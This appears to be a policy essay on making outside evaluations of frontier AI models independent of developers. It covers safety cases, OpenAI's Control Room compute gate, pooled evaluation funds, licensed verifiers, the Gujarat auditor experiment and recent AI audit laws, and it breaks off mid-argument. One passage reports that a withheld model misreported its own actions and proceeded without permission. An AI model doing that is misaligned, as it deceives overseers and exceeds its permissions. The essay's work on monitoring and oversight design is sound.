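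At present, the developer usually decides whether its own model has met the conditions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

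The developer knows its own systems best and can stop them fastest, but it also loses money when a release is delayed. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages.

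Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, it loses customers and influence, and the world may be no safer. METR, which helped to devise such pledges in 2023, had anticipated the problem. In his 2025 talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, describes an escape clause in the original proposal. A company could continue if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerably high and that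 stopping would make things worse, which is a much harder condition to meet than trailing a competitor. In return, it would notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was real.

The removal of the pledge shows how little outsiders can rely on a condition that the developer can remove. Once a failed evaluation no longer led to a pause, Anthropic probably also had less to gain from passing, and therefore from influencing the evaluator.

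Anthropic later slowed down without a pledge. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security progress fell short. Smaller internal research continued. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay is a sacrifice and deserves more weight than a promise, but Anthropic alone will decide whether security progress by January is good enough.

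### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a more formal condition, arguing that no developer should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which safety-critical industries have historically used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

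卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
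3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically. A new problem that undermines the safety case should also trigger a pause.

The veto is strong because one worried leader can stop a run that all the others support. The dissent report partly answers an objection in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. But the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI. The proposal would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but no veto.

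By November OpenAI had made some access to its research compute conditional on safety cases. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a system that already runs across the company's research infrastructure and gives each research job its own identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. Any job in which the model works as an agent needs an approved safety case. Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails during frontier research, all requests to the models are blocked until it is working again, and OpenAI planned to extend this rule to its other research within days.

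Control Room shows that a company can, in practice, make computing power depend on a safety review. It can't show whether the reviewers approve the right safety cases. An outside evaluator could learn more about that from how many cases the reviewers rejected or sent back, and from the dissent reports on the cases they approved.

### Compute withheld so far

In the closest documented example of compute being withheld over an evaluation, OpenAI restricted its own training. In August 2026, it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until smaller runs and evaluations had produced more evidence of alignment. OpenAI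 also kept many other jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems, with safety research given priority for the move. That order makes sense because delaying safety research would slow the repairs.

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

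This is good evidence that a developer can fail its own model. But customers would soon have noticed these faults, and Altman said that the model would not have been good for users, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. It is harder to hold back a model that customers love but that also helps a few people build a weapon, because the developer gives up much more by doing so.

In all these cases, the developer held back its own work, and no investor or cloud provider refused money or computing power because of an evaluation. Investment and computing contracts are often confidential, so such a condition could exist without outsiders knowing, but that possibility doesn't justify designing a new condition as if one had already worked.

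### Investors, cloud providers and governments

An investor could release its money in stages, for example by paying a developer $2 billion now and another $8 billion after an outside evaluation of the next model. But after paying the first $2 billion, the investor would own shares that would lose value if the model failed the evaluation, so it would have much the same interest as the developer in the model passing.

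Public shareholders have even less control. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News. People who buy shares in a listing pay at once, so they cannot withhold a later instalment, although they can sell their shares or vote against the directors.

An insurer has better incentives, because it collects a modest premium if all goes well and may have to pay a large claim if it doesn't. It could refuse to cover a model without an outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks when they sell to the state, and that public buyers require audits. A developer could still refuse to sell to the government. The policy limit also caps an insurer's losses, so the insurer has no financial reason to be stricter to prevent damage beyond that limit.

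AI developers need computing power every day, and a cloud provider could refuse to add capacity until a model had been evaluated. The provider would need a system like Control Room to make sure that the developer didn't use its existing capacity for the forbidden run. It would also lose sales while it withheld capacity, and some of the largest cloud companies own shares in AI developers. Google sells computing power and also builds rival models, so it might profit if a competitor failed. Whoever controls access should have no stake in either a pass or a failure. Developers with their own data centres could avoid this kind of condition altogether.

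A government can stop every developer at once, which largely removes Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Regulators would block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists the four areas outside testers would cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster.

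His November proposal went further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, and the government could block training as well as release if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. A developer would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. The longer wait would help evaluators because it is long enough to fit AEF-1's 20 business days. Companies would remain legally liable for harm even if their models passed the tests.

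OpenAI also wants binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards at each capability threshold. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say who would enforce this.

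Governments aren't neutral either. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and a government that sees its developers as a national asset may want them to pass safety evaluations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns about the opposite danger, a regulator with overly broad powers. Others doubt that any evaluation requirement is enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under such a ban, no test result would allow a developer to continue.

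### How a gate can make influence pay

The main risk of a gate is that it gives the developer a stronger incentive to influence the evaluator. Suppose a pass is worth $50 million in good publicity and easier sales without a gate, and $500 million if the next training run depends on it. If the developer can raise its chance of passing by 30 percentage points by influencing the evaluator, that influence is worth $15 million without the gate and $150 million with it.

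Suppose also that being caught influencing an evaluator costs a developer $400 million in fines and lost business, and that the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected penalty is $40 million, whether or not compute or funding depends on the evaluation.

| | Without a gate | With a gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a pass | $50 million | $500 million |
| Expected gain from influence | $15 million | $150 million |
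| Expected penalty at 10% detection | $40 million | $40 million |
| Does influence pay? | No | Yes |
| Detection rate at which it stops paying | 3.75% | 37.5% |

In general, influence is profitable when Δ*p* × *V* is greater than *d* × *F*, where Δ*p* is the increase in the chance of passing, *V* the value of a pass, *d* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. If a pass becomes ten times as valuable, detection has to be ten times as likely, or the penalty ten times as large, to deter the same influence. At 10% detection, the penalty would have to rise from $400 million to $1.5 billion.

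Another deterrent is to cancel the pass if the developer is caught influencing the evaluation. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of passing honestly and an 80% chance with influence. If caught, it now loses an expected $400 million (80% of the $500 million a pass is worth) on top of the $400 million penalty. Influence stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches 18.75%, half the earlier figure. This works only if the influence is discovered early, because a finished training run can't be undone.

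Smaller gates can also help. If the developer has to pass ten stages worth $50 million each, influencing any one of them has an expected gain of $15 million and an expected penalty of $40 million. If it tried to influence all ten, with a separate 10% risk each time, it would have a 65% chance of being caught. But if the same captured evaluator judges every stage, the developer may have to take the risk only once, which would remove the advantage of smaller gates.

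The example probably makes deterrence look easier than it is. It assumes that influence is an offence with a penalty, but much of the influence described so far broke no rule. A developer that allows only four days of testing, or leaves a feature out of the scope, pays no fine. For these kinds of influence *F* is close to zero, so even guaranteed detection wouldn't deter developers. The gate's rules therefore have to set minimums for testing time, access and scope, so that an evaluation that falls short of them can't release the compute or funding.

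### Conditions for a useful gate

The developer should not choose the evaluator, because doing so is one of the easiest ways to raise its chance of passing. If $500 million depends on a pass and the expected penalty for influencing the evaluation is $40 million, influence is unprofitable when it raises the chance of a pass by less than 8 percentage points. Having an independent party choose the evaluator could plausibly bring the effect below that level without anyone having to catch the developer.

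Whoever decides whether to release the compute or funding should not profit from a model passing its evaluation. A developer's board can also keep the power to withhold compute or funding as an extra protection, since it can act within hours, but it shouldn't be able to overrule an outside decision-maker's refusal.

The rules should also state in advance which test results count as crossing a limit. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) covers a leaked Anthropic draft under which the government would block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No test measures future deaths, so an evaluator would have to convert, for example, a virology test score into an estimate of casualties, and a developer could influence that conversion as easily as the test itself.

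Developers could also influence the measure that triggers an evaluation. OpenAI suggested basing its capability thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code. A developer that measures its own models could report one as below the threshold and avoid the evaluation.

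Fixed criteria can miss new dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways the existing tests did not cover. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. A gatekeeper that used only the old tests would have approved the model. But a developer that wants to resume using a model can also make the new tests too easy. A reasonable rule is that the evaluator may add a test at any time, but nobody may remove or relax one while a model is waiting for a decision.

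Finally, developers need a way to appeal. If an evaluator wrongly fails 5% of safe models, and passing is worth $500 million to the developer, these errors cost the developer of a safe model an average of $25 million per evaluation. Without a formal appeal, a developer with a good case would have to press the evaluator privately, and readers couldn't tell a fair correction from pressure. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured way to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions.

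A panel that neither side chose could hear the appeal within, say, 30 days, while the compute or funding stayed withheld. If an appeal released it automatically, every developer that failed would have a reason to appeal. The panel could order another evaluator to repeat a disputed test, but it should count both results. Otherwise, the developer could keep appealing until one evaluator passed the model by chance.

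## Separating payment and selection from the developer

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat have tested what happens when industrial plants no longer choose or pay the auditors who measure their pollution. The setting is far from AI, but no other experiment tests this remedy so directly.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

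The old system's rules already included safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. With fees that low, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

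The researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the auditor it got.
2. They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
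4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

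In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported readings within the legal limit less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the difference between the systems was not simply a result of the new one attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of this, and capping them reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation. It did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants cut pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. Similarly, more honest AI evaluations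 would make models safer only if somebody acts on the results.

### Why the experiment can't isolate the effect of pooling

All the plants under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much the central pool contributed. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts would work alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep picking lenient ones. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. Repeat measurements alone would be a weak deterrent, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

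The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Auditors' pollution readings at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so another change at the turn of the year could explain the jump.

The Gujarat pool also differed from the funds that people propose for AI in that the researchers raised the money themselves and the plants paid nothing into it. No plant could threaten to stop contributing, so the experiment can't show how a pool works when the companies being judged supply its budget.

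Repeat measurement may be the easiest part to copy. If an evaluator softens five results in a report and a second evaluator reruns each result with a probability of 20%, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five is rerun. The second evaluator would need the same model version and settings, and could repeat an automated test much more easily than a long conversation between a biologist and the model. But rerunning tests would not reveal a test that the developer had kept out of scope. Gujarat's rules prevented this problem by fixing which pollutants auditors had to measure.

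Random assignment is harder to copy in AI. A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit risked closure, while an AI developer can usually refuse an evaluator. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, whereas far fewer organisations can test whether a model helps someone make a virus. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator might therefore stay with one developer for two or three years before a third party reassigns it.

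### A pooled fund for AI evaluations

A *pooled fund* is a common fund, paid into by several developers or other donors, that pays evaluators in place of the developer evaluated. Koivula and Tlaie proposed one in July 2025, and Anthropic has since said that it favours pooled or government funding in the long term. Their plan has these steps:

1. The Frontier Model Forum brings the founding companies together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
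2. Each company contributes in proportion to what it invests in general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05% of capital spending, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Philanthropic donors can add to this.
3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with input from industry and civil society. This should also reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money.
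4. The fund decides who qualifies as an evaluator, based on experience in red-teaming and good internal security, and approves a set of methods that it can update.
5. The fund selects and pays the evaluator for each assessment.
6. Evaluators get a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

Five companies paying these amounts would supply $50 million to $250 million, at least three times METR's total contributions for 2024. But if the charge is based on capital spending, a developer that rents its data centres may owe very little, because it may record most of the cost as an operating expense, while a rival that builds its own would pay in full. Basing the charge on total spending on computing power would be fairer.

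Under the plan, individual companies would no longer choose their own evaluators, but it doesn't specify how the fund would choose them or who would appoint the nonprofit's directors. If the founding companies appointed the directors, the fund could choose evaluators that all the companies like. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators would be closer to the Gujarat method and leave less room for favours.

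Developers would probably want to veto some evaluators, sometimes for good reasons such as poor security. But they could easily misuse a veto that didn't require a stated reason. Suppose five evaluators qualify, and the developer knows that one is lenient. In a random draw, it has a 20% chance of getting the lenient one. If it can first reject two of the others, the chance rises to 33%, and if it can reject all four, it can choose its own evaluator. The fund should therefore require a reason for each veto and publish the number of vetoes.

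### Who controls the existing funds

The AI Safety Fund is the closest existing example because both developers and charitable donors support it. Koivula and Tlaie cite it as a precedent for independent management because an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it. An outside manager offers protection only while it has the job. If the Frontier Model Forum's members can replace the manager or take over the work themselves, they ultimately control the grants. Assessing such a fund therefore requires checking who runs it today and reading the clause on replacing the manager.

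Other pooled money comes mainly from donors. METR, for example, has received support through the Audacious Project and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, neither of which is run by a developer.

None of these arrangements assigns an evaluator to a developer. A new fund that only made grants would put more evaluators in METR's position. They would take no fees from developers but would still face the repeat-access problem. To solve that problem, the contributing developers would have to promise in advance to admit whichever evaluator the fund sends.

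### A $100 million pool with three contributors

Suppose developers A, B and C voluntarily fund a $100 million annual pool, with A paying 50%, B 35% and C 15%. After a harsh report, A hints that it may not contribute next year.

| Who leaves | Money left | Share paid by the largest remaining contributor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $100 million | 50% (A) |
| A | $50 million | 70% (B) |
| B | $65 million | 77% (A) |
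| C | $85 million | 59% (A) |

If A left the pool, the budget for testing all three developers would fall by half. B would then pay 70% of what remained and could make a stronger threat than A did. The pool would also depend more heavily on one of the two remaining developers if B or C left instead.

The pool still protects individual evaluators. If A had hired the critical evaluator directly, it could have cut off that evaluator's fee and kept paying the others. With the pool, A has to threaten the whole fund, which would hurt every evaluator, including those A likes. The pressure therefore shifts to the fund's managers, who might respond by assigning A a more lenient evaluator next time.

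A reserve would weaken the threat. With $100 million in reserve, the fund could replace A's contribution for two years while it looked for other donors. Requiring two years' notice before a company leaves would have a similar effect, if the company had to keep paying during that time. Limiting each contributor to a quarter of the budget would also help, but the fund would then need at least four contributors.

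If the law requires the contributions, A can't leave the fund without leaving the market. But all three companies could still want lenient tests. Suppose a stricter biology test delays their launches and costs them $200 million a year in total. They would save twice their contributions by persuading the fund to drop it. The companies have some opposing interests, since A would be happy to see B tested strictly, but a common standard applies to A as well.

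The fund's rules can limit contributors' influence. Contributors could advise on whether a test is practical without voting on which tests to use, and people with no ties to the industry could hold most board seats. The law should fix the contribution rate for several years. Otherwise, companies could ask legislators to lower it after the first unfavourable report.

### Paying evaluators from public money

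A government can pay evaluators from general taxation, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. Developers then can't directly threaten the evaluators' budget. A public body with legal powers could also assign evaluators and require developers to give them access to models. The main objection is that the government may have its own interest in the result.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, are concerned about secret loyalties, where a model looks for chances to advance a particular person's or group's interests. They think the US executive branch has strong reasons to search for loyalties to foreign powers or AI companies, but little reason to search for a loyalty to itself. Every US government body now able to evaluate the most advanced models is part of that branch.

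The executive branch also has considerable power over developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. Other departments control export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues argue that officials might not have to ask for a favour, because a company that hopes for contracts or quicker approval could bias its model on its own initiative. They do not claim that any company has done this.

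One proposal is for Congress to set up an independent technical team with legal authority to test both the models the government uses and the commercial versions. The team might belong to an existing congressional agency or to a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The same could happen to a team that depends on yearly appropriations if it publishes a report that annoys the majority party.

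The objection is also stronger for some tests than others. An administration that wanted a model to favour it would be a poor judge of whether the model has secret loyalties, but it has no obvious reason to hide that a model helps terrorists make a virus, unless it badly wants the country's developers to succeed. A government could therefore pay for most tests and leave the tests that concern its own conduct to an evaluator outside the executive branch.

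### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

Some lawmakers would rather use *independent verification organisations*, or IVOs, which are private bodies the government licenses to check developers against set safety outcomes. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to the policy writer Dean Ball. Supporters argue that governments understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules quickly become outdated. They say competing IVOs could keep improving their methods while the government decides what counts as safe enough.

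Fathom (2026), which has promoted the idea in American legislatures, points out that the government could revoke the licence of an IVO whose work "does not hold up in the field". An IVO that passed dangerous models could therefore lose its whole business.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, objects that under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. IVOs would compete for clients, who might prefer a lenient one. The old system in Gujarat supports this objection. Its private, certified auditors competed with each other and could lose their certificates for false reports. Competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. The regulator believed the reports were unreliable and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

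The threat to revoke a licence works only if the government can find out which reports were wrong. In Gujarat, an engineering college could check a report by measuring the same chimney again. If regulators judge an IVO only by what happens after a model is deployed, they may not learn that it was wrong about a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. A licensing agency would therefore need to have other evaluators repeat some of each IVO's tests.

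Under licensing, the agency could draw each developer's IVO from its list of licensed bodies instead of letting the developer choose. It could also collect a fixed fee from the developer and pass it on to the IVO. IVOs could still compete to qualify for the list, but developers could no longer reward a lenient one. The agency would have to protect its own staff from lobbying, but one list would be much easier to watch than dozens of private contracts.

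### Insurers with their own money at risk

LawAI would prefer mandatory liability insurance, which puts the insurer's own money at stake. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but an insurer that was regularly too lenient would lose money, whereas a lenient IVO might only gain clients.

Insurance and inspection have been combined before. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe it as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now also check cars and medical devices. The boiler owners paid for their own inspections, but they had reason to want careful ones because they shared the cost of an accident.

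AI risks are harder to insure than boiler explosions, which happen one at a time and often enough for an insurer to learn which designs are dangerous. A serious AI accident could harm people in many countries at once, and insurers have few past claims from which to calculate a premium. Koivula and Tlaie therefore see insurance as a long-term addition to their fund. They also argue that it needs strong liability laws, because an insurer risks little if courts can't hold the developer responsible.

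Even with such laws, the policy's coverage limit weakens the insurer's incentive to reduce risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and the policy covers up to $5 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million. Tests and repairs that removed the danger for $80 million would be well worth doing, but the insurer would save money by skipping them. Insurers are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to the rare catastrophes that many safety evaluations cover.

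An insurer could still improve the selection of evaluators by choosing one itself and recovering the cost through the developer's premium. The evaluator would then have a client that wants to know about faults. The evaluator would still need access to the model, so the policy should let the insurer refuse cover if the developer limits the tests.

### What the California laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that they aim to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology. Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside evaluator.

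The first law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of IVOs under a state agency. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The company also can't control the IVO, and the IVO can't depend on the company for its operations or management. Developers can still choose their IVO. Like OpenAI's promise to its assessors, the ban on tying payment to results doesn't remove the incentive to please a developer in the hope of another contract.

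In California, an audit under the law's standards can help a developer that is sued over harm caused by a model. A court may consider the audit, though it doesn't decide the case. According to LawAI, an earlier version of the bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits altogether if they met an accredited body's standards. The weaker benefit in the final law gives developers less reason to look for a lenient IVO.

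Developers can also influence the criteria for designating IVOs. The state agency must form working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which requirements are practical, but they will also help decide who may judge their employers.

The second law, AB 1405, covers conflicts of interest in more detail. It creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not accept an audit if it has financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. During an audit, auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept employment with the company being audited. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from accepting such employment for 12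 months afterwards, but lawmakers removed this cooling-off period, so auditors can start job talks with the company once the audit ends.

The rule on people moving from developers to auditors remains in a narrower form. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit firm may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. A former employee from another team could still take part. Auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

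Both laws define a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help design a virus may fall outside that definition. If so, an evaluator could run such a test without registering, and the conflict-of-interest rules for covered audits would not apply.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brings the opening of the register forward to 2027. According to Mondaq, he also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place IVOs inside AI companies and have them verify the companies' safety documents. If California did this, embedded evaluation would no longer depend entirely on a developer's invitation.

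### Illinois, Congress and Europe

The Illinois legislature has passed a stronger measure, SB 315, which requires independent outside audits. IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, identifies this requirement as the main difference from similar laws in California and New York. Even when an audit is mandatory, the developer may still get to choose the auditor.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has two levels of outside checks. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to continuously judge whether the framework is good enough. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, puts the threshold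 for the second group at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years.

A company could pass the yearly audit by following a weak framework, whereas an IVO could object that the framework itself is inadequate, so the IVO's independence matters more. Yet LawAI includes the FRONTIER Act among the proposals under which developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would review the market each year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. The review could show that a few lenient IVOs were winning most of the clients, but Commerce would still have to act on the finding.

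*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The bill would replace state safety laws for the most advanced AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. A single national system could save developers from answering to several regulators, but any weakness in its rules for choosing IVOs would apply nationwide.

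The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators in certain circumstances. Each developer chooses its own evaluator. It can go without one if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The exception for failed searches is reasonable in a small field, but a developer could too easily qualify for it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

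The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies only on companies' promises. The Associated Press reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives at the White House as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight.

In this table, "unconfirmed" marks a term that a reader would need to check in the measure itself.

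| Measure | Outside check required? | Who selects | Who pays | Conflicts barred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, in practice | Developer may | Payment tied to results; control by the developer |
| California AB 1405 | No | Developer, in practice | Unconfirmed | Ties that impair independence; job talks during the audit; reviewing one's own work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
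| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, for large developers | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Includes conflict rules; details unconfirmed |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | Developer | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| White House accord | Promised, not legally required | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Which measures developers have backed

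Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair concern for a company that operates in many states. The final version of SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

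OpenAI's lobbyists also back regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, according to amuse on X's summary of Washington Examiner reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer is pressing for mandatory government review instead and has said that outside audits alone are not enough.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the European code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined the White House accord, which commits them to less.

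Developers' support for these measures shows that several of them accept outside checks. OpenAI's support shows that it also accepts legal rules for the people who carry out those checks. This support doesn't show that developers would accept an evaluator they hadn't chosen, because none of the measures is known to require that. A developer could show that it would, without waiting for a law, by agreeing to pay a fixed sum into a pool for several years and to admit whichever qualified evaluator the pool assigns.

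## Relying on reputation, disclosure and professional standards

Until developers accept evaluators they haven't chosen, readers have to rely partly on an evaluator's wish to protect its reputation. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, makes this argument for its own work in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. The company says it uses only experts with public reputations, not anonymous raters, and argues that a developer would find it harder to quietly capture or pressure people who have spent decades building those reputations.

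The argument works only if someone discovers that a report was wrong, traces the error to the evaluator, and shows that it was more than an honest mistake. The discovery also has to hurt the evaluator more than losing a client would.

Evaluators also have a reputation with developers, for being discreet and easy to work with. A harsh report can improve an evaluator's standing with the public but damage its standing with developers. Developers react within days, while the public may need years to find out that a lenient report was wrong.

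### When softening a finding pays

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to call a borderline result "high risk". If it does, the developer will hire another evaluator next time, and the evaluator will lose $1 million in future profit. Softening the finding, or *shading* it, keeps the client. But if someone exposes the shading, the evaluator loses the $18 million it expected to earn from other clients.

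If the chance of exposure is *q*, shading gains $1 million and has an expected cost of *q* × $18 million. It therefore pays whenever *q* is below 1/18, or about 5.6%.

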